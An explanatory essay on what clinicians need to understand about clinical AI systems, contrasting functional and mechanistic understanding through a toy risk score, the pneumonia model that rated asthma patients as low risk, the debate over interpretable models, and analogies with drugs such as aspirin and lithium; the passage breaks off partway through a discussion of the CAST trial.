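# Functional and Mechanistic Understanding of AI Systems in Clinical Medicine

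## Two ways to understand an AI system

Doctors and nurses increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying or suggest a treatment. Software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient is called clinical decision support. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can inspect their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasoning in between. Whether clinicians can safely act on such outputs depends on what they have to understand about a system before using it.

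Understanding of an AI system can be mechanistic or functional. Mechanistic understanding is knowing the parts and internal steps by which the system turns an input into an output. Functional understanding is being able to anticipate the system's outputs, how they change with the input and when they are likely to be wrong, and to use them accordingly. A nurse who has worked with a program for three years may know how it performs on elderly patients in a rural clinic without knowing anything about its code, while an engineer who knows every line of the code may have no idea how it performs there.

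Clinical medicine works reasonably well despite a good deal of ignorance about mechanisms, as the philosopher Thomas Grote points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). Science often has a poor grasp of how the body works, what causes a disease or why a drug helps, and very few clinicians could explain how an ultrasound machine or a CT scanner works. Grote argues that a model's opacity matters when it gets in the way of something clinicians need to do. He identifies two such tasks, which are carrying a model's performance over from its training data to the patients of a new hospital, and deciding when to follow the model and when to overrule it. Functional understanding would be enough for both if clinicians could get it without looking inside the model, but most of the disagreement is about whether they can.

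### Parts and purposes

The two terms come from psychology. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* starts with the example of a fawn born with white spots. The fawn has spots because of its genes and its environment before birth, but also because they hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground. In this original sense, mechanistic understanding rests on parts, processes and immediate causes, while functional understanding rests on functions, goals and purposes.

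Another example, an alarm clock, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it to distinguish two strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what an object will do. Taking the physical stance means working out what will happen from the electronic components and the laws of physics. In the design stance, a person assumes that the object is an alarm clock and works as alarm clocks do, so they press a few buttons and expect a noise some hours later. This is quick and requires no knowledge of what Dennett called "the innards", but the prediction holds only while the clock works as designed.

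Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use an example from the psychologist William James to explain how people can predict what a system will do without knowing its inner workings. Romeo moves towards Juliet much as iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a wall is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it while Romeo climbs over. Because Romeo's goal is fixed and his path varies, anyone who knows the goal can predict where he will end up without knowing the route. After training, a network that reads X-rays normally has a fixed path from pixels to diagnosis, so in that respect it is more like the filings than Romeo. Its purpose is to find disease, but knowing that purpose does not guarantee that the path will still lead to the right diagnosis when conditions change.

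Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld defend two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker one, the weak differentiation thesis, holds that mechanistic and functional understanding are about importantly different things. The evidence comes from experiments on how people reason. In one, participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern comes from a particular gene and attracts the butterflies that pollinate it. They explained in a sentence why narps are speckled, then judged whether new plants would share the narp's other features. Participants who had given a functional explanation were more willing than the others to generalise to a plant that also attracted butterflies. For living things such as the narp, they were also less willing to generalise to a plant that shared the gene.

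The strong differentiation thesis holds that functional and mechanistic understanding are different kinds of understanding, meaning different relations between a mind and the world. A difference in their objects is not enough to establish this, because people use statistics and geometry for different sorts of inference and both are still knowledge. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld offer two tentative arguments for the thesis. First, a person who learns that an alarm clock is for waking people can judge whether it does so well, whereas a causal process alone provides no standard for judging it. Second, functional understanding depends less on how things actually happened. A person can understand why the clock beeped without ever finding out whether its works are electronic or pneumatic, while a mechanistic explanation has to describe how the beep was actually produced.

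The argument about standards matters for clinical purposes, but it hardly matters whether the strong thesis is true. To call an output an error, clinicians need to know what the system is for, and they cannot learn that by examining its parts.

People overestimate how well they understand the workings of devices such as helicopters and flush toilets. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One possible explanation is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it.

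### How "functional" changed its meaning

In writing on AI the word drifted away from purpose. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, a paper about medicine, observed that "understanding" in their field usually meant functional understanding. By this they meant a description of how the model behaves from the outside, with no attempt to get at its inner workings. Goals have dropped out of that definition, and what remains is the pattern that connects inputs with outputs. (Holzinger and colleagues did not think this was enough for medicine. They wanted human experts to be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand.)

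In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez takes the distinction directly from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. His definition of functional understanding keeps the model's purpose but adds the relation between its input features and its decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the benefit as a user's ability to predict how a model's outputs will change when its inputs change, which is far from knowing that a fawn's markings serve as camouflage.

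Knowing only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs leaves out its purpose. A clinician can know that a mortality score rises with age and still not know whether the hospital bought it to ration intensive care beds or to decide whom to send home. The same output may be good enough for one use and dangerous for the other. The definition of functional understanding given at the start therefore includes both the input-output relationship and the purpose. Clinicians need the first to anticipate outputs, and the second to recognise errors and use the result sensibly.

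The word "functional" has a third use, which can be misleading. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. For a hospital risk score, this might be knowing that the score is a weighted sum of ten measurements. Structural transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm, which in this example might be knowing how the hospital's software calculates the sum. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. It might be knowing that last night the blood pressure field was empty and the software filled in a normal value. All three concern what happens inside the system, so Creel's functional transparency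 belongs with mechanistic understanding despite its name.

### Three tests

Functional understanding shows in what a person can do. Three abilities make reasonable tests of it:

- Predicting an output: given a patient, the clinician can say roughly what the system will return before seeing it.
- Predicting a change: the clinician can say how the output would move if the patient were ten years older, or had a normal temperature.
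- Predicting an error: the clinician can say for which patients, or in which circumstances, the output is likely to be wrong.

None of these depends on how the clinician gained the ability. It might come from long experience with the system, published test results, or the formula itself.

Some philosophers of science treat understanding as an ability. Páez's later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, draws on Henk de Regt, who describes understanding as a skill in using what one knows. De Regt gives the example of a student who, asked why the planet is warming, correctly answers that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has increased. The student knows the cause, but without some model of the greenhouse effect cannot connect it to the warming, and so does not yet understand the warming. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski give a more exact criterion, that understanding something means being able to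 draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. Ylikoski adds that we judge people's understanding by their performance, not by guessing at the pictures in their heads. This is convenient for medicine, because researchers can test a performance.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* and sort the relevant abilities into six groups. Roughly in order of difficulty, these are recognizing what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a different result, explaining, and designing such a system. Two of the tests above fall under predicting. The test about errors combines predicting with assessing, which they describe as judging accurately when something about a system is inadequate or has an unacceptable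 risk of being inadequate. Designing a system requires mechanistic understanding, as does explaining one in full, component by component.

Speith and colleagues note that a person can learn to predict a system purely by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing its components, although in practice accurate prediction often takes some insight into how the system turns inputs into outputs. Conversely, they note that someone who can explain how an output came about, such as a software engineer looking at a chest X-ray, may not know enough about the subject to tell whether the output was appropriate.

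### A score with two findings

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a hospital uses a score that estimates the risk of death for patients with a chest infection. The score looks at two findings only:

log-odds of death = −3 + 1.2 (if the patient is confused) + 0.9 (if the patient is breathing rapidly)

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a patient with both findings, the log-odds are −3 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.9, so the probability of death is 28.9%.

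Dr Hall has read the formula and knows nothing else about the score. When asked what the score would be if this patient were not confused, Hall leaves out the 1.2, gets −2.1 and answers 10.9%. Hall can also say that confusion counts for more than rapid breathing, and that low blood pressure does not affect the score.

Dr Reyes has never seen the formula but has kept a record of patients' outcomes. Of 200 patients at this hospital with a score of 28.9%, 30 (15%) died. Unlike Hall, Reyes can therefore say how many patients like this one die here. If the score were right for this hospital, about 58 of the 200 would have died, and chance alone would almost never produce a number as low as 30.

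Each of them is stuck on the other's question. The figure of 15% contains no trace of the weight on confusion, and the formula contains no fact about this hospital's patients. (Hall's 10.9% is also a statement about the score only. A sedative that made a patient less confused would lower the score, and might do nothing for the patient's chance of survival.)

The score is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output. Mechanistic understanding of such a model provides part of functional understanding, because Hall can use the formula to predict outputs and changes in outputs. However simple the model is, mechanistic understanding is not enough to predict its errors, because those also depend on the patients.

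Reyes could learn the rest without seeing the formula. Two yes-or-no findings allow only four combinations, and entering each into the software would return 4.7% for neither finding, 10.9% for rapid breathing alone, 14.2% for confusion alone and 28.9% for both. Those four numbers describe the score's behaviour completely. Páez objects to this kind of tinkering in general. He argues that it yields only generalisations with a very weak basis, and that real what-if reasoning has to start from knowledge of how the model works. His objection fails for a score with four possible inputs, but it is strong for a system that reads an X-ray with a million pixels, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible images, and the next patient's image will not be among those tried.

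### Why large networks are hard to read

Most current systems for reading images and producing text are deep neural networks. These networks pass their input through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a function to the sum and passes the result on. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

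Hatherley and colleagues describe this opacity using a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot explain how its training data produced its weights. In a hospital, inference opacity comes mostly from the network's size. A doctor who inspected a diagnostic system would find millions of weights attached to features of text or images, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Training opacity arises because the result of training is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples, so even someone who had studied every scan in the training set could not predict the finished model.

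Páez thinks a complete printout of the weights would not help, and a comparison with the two-finding score shows why. In that score, confusion adds 1.2 to the log-odds for every patient. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so there is no single number to look up for confusion. Páez also argues that very different sets of weights can give almost the same accuracy, and concludes that nobody can verify which set produced an output. This argument seems weaker, because a developer who has the network that a particular hospital runs can read off its weights exactly. The difficulty is making sense of them. Research in mechanistic interpretability attempts this by trying to identify the internal features and computations of trained networks, so far with partial results.

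Models other than neural networks can also be opaque. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who noted that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A formula like Dr Hall's but with 4,000 terms would be interpretable in name only.

### Explanations that are not quite true

Few people can follow a large network, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a black box's output produced afterwards by a second method that approximates the black box. In Grote's toy example, a model predicts that a patient in intensive care is at high risk of kidney failure. A tool called LIME might attribute 25% of the prediction to the patient's age, 20% to high blood pressure, 15% to high creatinine (a substance the kidneys normally clear from the blood), and so on. LIME calculates these figures by varying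 the input slightly and recording how the output changes. Another common tool, SHAP, divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. For images, developers usually use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the output.

All of these are approximations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Páez accepts that they are not literally true but denies that this makes them useless. A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, and these distortions help passengers understand the network, as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed may well understand the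 collapse, even though the theory is strictly false. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough", which always means true enough for some purpose. Hatherley and colleagues use the same idea to defend post-hoc explanations in medicine.

The argument holds only if people who use an approximation know where it stops being reliable. Most passengers know not to judge walking distance from a subway map, but it is much less clear that doctors know what the equivalent mistake would be with a saliency map.

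A post-hoc explanation does not give a clinician mechanistic understanding in the strict sense, because a separate method produces it and the system's own steps may differ from those it describes. It could still improve functional understanding if it helps clinicians predict when the system's output will change or be wrong. Experiments need to test whether it does, because an explanation can look plausible without improving those predictions.

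### Measuring accuracy, and where it stops holding

Much of what clinicians can know about a system from the outside comes from statistics. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Halving every risk score would leave it unchanged, so a model with an excellent AUC can still give risks of death that are twice the true ones.

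The positive predictive value is the share of positive results or alerts that are correct. If the hospital's software had raised an alarm about impending death for each of Dr Reyes's 200 patients, 30 alarms would have been correct, a positive predictive value of 15%. This number depends heavily on how common the condition is. If an alert catches 80% of the patients who have a condition and also goes off for 10% of those who do not, 47% of its alerts are correct when one patient in ten has the condition, but only about 7% are correct when one in a hundred has it, even with the same software and settings.

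A model's performance figure describes the patients on whom it was measured. External validation means testing the model on patients from a place or period that did not supply its training data. This often matters because of distribution shift, a difference in patients or equipment between the training data and the setting where the model is now used. Grote lists some ordinary causes, such as a hospital labeling its data differently, serving a different population, or using different cameras. A special danger is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Such a model can look excellent until it is used in a hospital where the cue is missing.

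Distribution shift is also Páez's main reason for thinking that purely functional understanding is not enough. On this view, relying on a model's record alone means trusting it like an oracle. Patterns that held in past data may not hold in future data, and being confident that the model has found the right ones requires some understanding of how it works. Páez also argues that accountability requires knowing why a model produced a particular output. When an unexpected output has harmed someone, investigators cannot determine who was at fault from the model's earlier accuracy.

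The first argument is strong against a clinician who knows only a single accuracy figure from a brochure. It is weaker against Dr Reyes, who checked the score against local deaths and caught an error that nobody could have found by examining the formula. But Reyes's count covers only patients already treated. If the hospital starts admitting much older patients next winter, the 15% may be wrong too, and Reyes will find out only after some of them have died. Someone who knew that the formula ignores age could raise the question in the autumn.

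Grote argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Larger and more varied training data could achieve this even if nobody understands the model. In medicine, though, datasets tend to be small, privacy rules make sharing difficult, and there are usually too many misleading cues to remove them all beforehand. Grote therefore wants developers to check which cues a model uses, and thinks the most promising approach is to build interpretable components into the model from the start.

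Knowing about a system's errors helps only if the clinician acts on that knowledge. Over-reliance, or automation bias, is following a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have known better. Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians and junior clinicians deferred to the model. Dr Reyes knows that 28.9% on the screen means 15% at this hospital, but at four in the morning, with eleven patients waiting, Reyes may still act on the displayed number.

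## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers on a project in Pittsburgh built real versions of the kind of score that Dr Hall and Dr Reyes used. They wanted to know which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs far less and is also safer for people who are not very ill.

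*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the ideal model as one that needed only a few findings and that a doctor could work out on paper. For safety, the project's clinicians also required that no more than about 1% of the patients the model labelled low risk should die.

The most accurate models the team could train were neural networks. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings as Dr Hall's formula does. That margin overstates the network's advantage. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported matching figures for 686 test patients, but its models predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care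 as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 800 patients but 0.77 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how its variables were chosen. A set of 35 readable if-then rules scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the network. On the project's other dataset, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

The rules came from a program that derives statements such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk" from patient records. On one of the datasets, it also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

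*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) attributes this rule to the treatment that asthma patients received. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a doctor who followed it would have sent home patients like those who had survived because of intensive care. The explanation rests on this later account, co-written by Rich Caruana, a member of the original project. The account gives no figures for the explanation, and the project's main papers of 1997 and 2005 do not mention the rule.

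The project decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Its members inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule program had learned it. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or the asthma feature, so this error alone would not have stopped them. According to Caruana and colleagues, they feared similar patterns that they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive treatment, which could lead a network to rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. They had no evidence that this had happened, but they could not rule it out by inspecting the network.

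The project therefore used only models its members could interpret, such as logistic regression. Their logistic regression model also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

### An accurate model that people can read

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. The records covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 46 features for each patient, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. Of these patients, 10.86% had died. The model has this form:

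log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term, β₀, is a baseline that is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one feature, such as age, into an amount to add to or subtract from the log-odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Statisticians call this model a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms and a straight line for every fⱼ.

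The fitting procedure first builds the single-feature curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors. Caruana and colleagues kept the best ten pairs, giving the model 56 terms that a person can view as graphs. The age curve, for instance, is flat at roughly −0.25 until about 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 by 86. The graph for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among patients with cancer. To get a prediction, a person adds the value from each graph to the baseline and converts the total to a probability.

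On 4,352 test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Two black-box methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana and colleagues did not list a neural network in this comparison, but neural networks had earlier beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. Logistic regression seems to have scored lower largely because experts had divided measurements such as age into bands when preparing its data. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

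The asthma pattern was still there. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma patients, these patients get help earlier or receive more aggressive treatment. They had not confirmed this, but it gives some support to the fear that had stopped the project from using the networks.

The case also shows that a readable model helps only if someone reads it with the right question in mind. The 1990s team had readable models of the same patients but, according to Caruana and colleagues, had not recognised either pattern. The rule sets for this dataset contained 204 rules on average, a lot to check by eye.

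Editing a term changes a patient's predicted risk by shifting the log-odds. Take a patient whose other terms cancel out, so that the risk before counting asthma is the average 10.86%, or −2.105 in log-odds. A hypothetical asthma term of −0.3 lowers the log-odds to −2.405 and the predicted risk to 8.3%. Setting the term to zero returns the risk to 10.9%, while changing it to +0.3 gives log-odds of −1.805 and a risk of 14.1%. Neither edit changes the predictions for patients without asthma.

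The new value is a doctor's estimate, though, because nobody recorded what would have happened to these patients at home. If a developer left asthma out of the model from the start, related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect, and the pattern would be harder to find. In slides for a 2022 talk called *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features in during training and edit them afterwards.

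### Whether the model was wrong

The philosopher Alex John London disputes that the asthma prediction was an error. He argues that the unedited model estimates who will die under standard care, and that pneumonia patients with asthma do die less often under that care. London sees the error as using this estimate to decide who gets the care. A hospital could instead use the same unedited model to look for patients who do badly despite standard treatment and might benefit from more. London concludes that developers should work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model for those decisions and restrict it to them, all of which is possible with a black box.

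Caruana accepts the point about prediction but disagrees about how to make the model safe. In the slides, he calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

London also has a good argument against relying on edits. Every patient in the database received hospital treatment, so every term in the model mixes the danger of a condition with the effect of the care that usually goes with it. Correcting the asthma term, an obvious case, leaves 55 others that may have the same flaw to a lesser degree.

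London suggests that even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care if it had fuller records of each patient's treatment. That works only if a fair number of asthma patients did not receive intensive care and were otherwise similar to those who did. If doctors sent nearly all asthma patients to intensive care, or kept out only the mildest cases, even detailed records contain no fair comparison. The project had also aimed to guide admissions from the beginning, so limiting the model to what its data could support would have meant giving up that aim or testing the model on new patients.

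The original researchers, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, considered such a test in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). They wrote that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical because some very ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some would see the model's predictions. Such trials are feasible. The project's 2005 paper cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors who were given a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources with no harm to patients' well-being. But such a trial measures average results, and if only a small share of the patients had asthma, a few extra deaths among them could easily go unnoticed in the total.

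### Finding the fault from the outside

Checking the asthma patients separately, as Dr Reyes did with the patients who scored 28.9%, would not have revealed the asthma problem to someone with only functional understanding. Suppose the test data include 1,000 patients with asthma, all treated in hospital and otherwise average, and 83 of them died. The unedited model gives each of them a risk of 8.3%, so it predicts 83 deaths, exactly the number that occurred. The edited model gives each a risk of 14.1% and predicts 141 deaths, so this check would favour the dangerous unedited model over the repaired one.

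External validation would not help either if the other hospitals also sent their asthma patients to intensive care. Caruana writes in the slides that a model gets high accuracy on the test set by predicting these patterns.

Cooper and colleagues met a form of this difficulty in 2005, when they estimated what would happen if doctors followed their network. Following it would have meant sending home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, of whom 5 (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network seemed at least as safe while using far fewer beds, and the team estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers acknowledged having to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home. Under that assumption, a patient who recovered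 because of hospital treatment counts as evidence for sending similar patients home.

A better method is to ask how the outcome data arose, which requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Members of the project did this. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that, because their database held only hospital patients, any model built from it actually predicted the risk of dying in hospital. Two years later, Cooper and colleagues wrote that anyone using such a model to decide admissions would have to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. A doctor who knew that asthma patients usually went to intensive care could have seen that this assumption was doubtful for them.

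This is functional understanding. Its weakness is that the warning applies to every patient in the database and does not single out asthma. Someone still has to think of each group that receives unusual care, and may miss one.

Experimenting with the model can shorten that search. An investigator could run every patient's record through the network twice, once with asthma marked "yes" and once with it marked "no", and see which way the prediction moves. The team had inferred how the network treated asthma, and this test would have let them observe it. Repeating the test for each of the 46 features is practical, and so is testing all 1,035 pairs. However, there are 15,180 possible groups of three, and a network's predictions can depend on even larger combinations. An investigator who has looked at all 56 graphs in the additive model has seen everything that affects its predictions. This mechanistic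 understanding provides an assurance that experiments on a network cannot, and the project's members wanted that assurance when they turned the networks down.

The model's graphs only show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. They look the same whether a condition protects people or prompts doctors to treat them more aggressively. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their model causally, since its curves reflect correlations and would change if they added or removed related features. To recognise that the asthma term is dangerous, a reader also needs to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

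### The price of a readable model

The project's choice has since become a general recommendation. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for consequential decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes after the fact. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, and calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

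Rudin says the constraints that make a model interpretable depend on the field. They might require the model to use only a few variables, or to add up separate effects as Caruana's does. Rudin also counts a model as a black box if a company keeps it secret. Rudin's slides give the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. People who can recalculate a score themselves have a chance of catching such a mistake, which can harm an individual even if the program is accurate overall.

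The pneumonia data support Rudin on accuracy. In the 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues used each of eight models to select a given share of patients, from 10% to 60%, as likely survivors, and counted how many of those patients died. The models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. A one-point difference would mean 13 more deaths among 1,300 patients sent home, but the study was too small to show that the differences were real. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 27,000 cases to distinguish logistic regression from the other models, and more than two million for some comparisons.

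Caruana and colleagues found the same on a much bigger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. They trained their models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. The additive model and the best black box both had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for logistic regression. In the later slides, Caruana states flatly that the trade-off no longer exists for tabular data (data that fit in a table, such as ages and laboratory results), citing comparisons from 2020 and 2021.

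But the readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study every graph looking for another problem like the asthma one. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's risk, and say that usually fewer than 100 matter. This is a good way to understand one prediction but a poor way to find a term that wrongly lowers risk, because the terms that raise risk most come first and such a term ends up at the bottom. A model this large offers much less of the assurance that made the pneumonia model attractive.

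Grote is sympathetic to Rudin but doubts that simple models are enough for every task. The studies in which AI matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning. An X-ray is not a table of 46 meaningful features, and Grote thinks a decision tree or regression model is unlikely to be an equal substitute where a network performs extremely well. Grote treats whether accuracy and interpretability conflict as an empirical question that a new type of network could reopen at any time. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because there was too much information to take in.

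Grote therefore distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which uses simple models throughout, from a moderate version that builds readable components into a deep network. As an example of the moderate version, Grote uses a network that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, developed to judge whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. It compares the suspicious area with typical examples from its training and shows the doctor which regions it used. By Grote's account, its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and nobody had shown how it compared with an unconstrained network or whether doctors made fewer mistakes with it. Developers call a network interpretable if they build a highlighting component into its last layers, but they call a similar component added on top a post-hoc explanation. Grote is not sure that the built-in component is any more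 faithful.

If accuracy and interpretability do conflict, someone has to decide which to give up. London argues that a general preference for simple models is dangerous, because a less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. Grote prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs consistently across hospitals to one that does brilliantly under some conditions but can fail badly under others. The asthma case makes London's position harder to defend, because the dangerous prediction improved the model's score on the usual measure of accuracy. Two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many patients they would harm once doctors act on their predictions, and a model with a slightly lower AUC may be safer.

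Researchers still build black-box models for closely related tasks. In *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) tested a model that combines many decision trees and uses data from the first six hours in hospital to identify pneumonia patients who are unlikely to deteriorate or die. They validated it externally on records from a Boston hospital. All of the patients had already been admitted with dangerously low blood oxygen, so a low score reflects how patients fared with hospital treatment and would not justify sending them home without it.

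## Drugs prescribed before anyone knew how they worked

London's defence of the unedited pneumonia model belongs to a broader argument, which London put forward in 2019, about how much anyone has to understand a medical tool before using it. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. They rely on evidence that the drugs help patients, and London thinks the same kind of evidence should be enough for an AI system. The argument has five steps:

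1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy.
2. When a theory about causes conflicts with a careful test of results, the test is usually the better guide.
3. An opaque AI system that has passed careful tests is therefore in much the same position as many accepted treatments.
4. A less accurate system harms patients through missed disease and needless tests.
5. Without good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for this harm, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice".

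London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know nearly all the causes that matter for a bridge, so they can explain its design and calculate how it will behave under load. Doctors are often more like the person in Aristotle's example who has learned from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy but cannot say why. Aristotle thought this person would get better results than someone who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

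London supports the second step by citing the failure rate of new drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and about half of those that reach phase III, the large trials near the end of the process, fail there. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* points out that trials usually test compounds already supported by laboratory research on mechanisms. Many of the drugs that failed had therefore looked promising in theory.

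London wants hospitals to require more than a good accuracy figure before adopting a black box. London's proposal to restrict the pneumonia model to tested uses would apply to every system, much as a drug's licence names the conditions it may treat. Trials should compare each system with existing care and measure what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards. Together, these steps would provide much more functional understanding than an AUC alone.

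### Aspirin and lithium

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. For about 70 years, doctors gave people aspirin without knowing how it relieved pain, and it worked as well as it does now. The discovery was still useful because it helped explain why aspirin makes people bleed more easily and why a small daily dose can prevent some heart attacks. Aspirin blocks prostaglandins by disabling an enzyme that blood platelets also need to make a clotting substance.

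The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and it became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Researchers have since found that it inhibits several enzymes, but they have not established which of these effects steadies a patient's mood.

Doctors don't know how lithium acts on the brain, but they know a great deal about how the body handles it. The dose that helps is not far below the dose that poisons, so they measure the concentration in the patient's blood. The kidneys remove lithium, so dehydration, ibuprofen and some diuretics can raise the concentration to a dangerous level. Knowing how the body handles a drug is also a form of mechanistic understanding. The philosopher Jeremy Howick notes in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) that researchers understand relatively well how the body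 absorbs, distributes and gets rid of drugs.

### Theories that failed in trials

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that this was false. Later, oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer enough chemotherapy to destroy their bone marrow, then returned marrow they had collected beforehand. They expected the higher doses to kill more of the cancer, but in randomised trials the women lived no longer than those who had ordinary doses. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. Researchers stopped the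 trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the others.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a theory that seemed even more likely to be right. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats that start in its lower chambers, and survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore expected that suppressing the beats with drugs would save lives.

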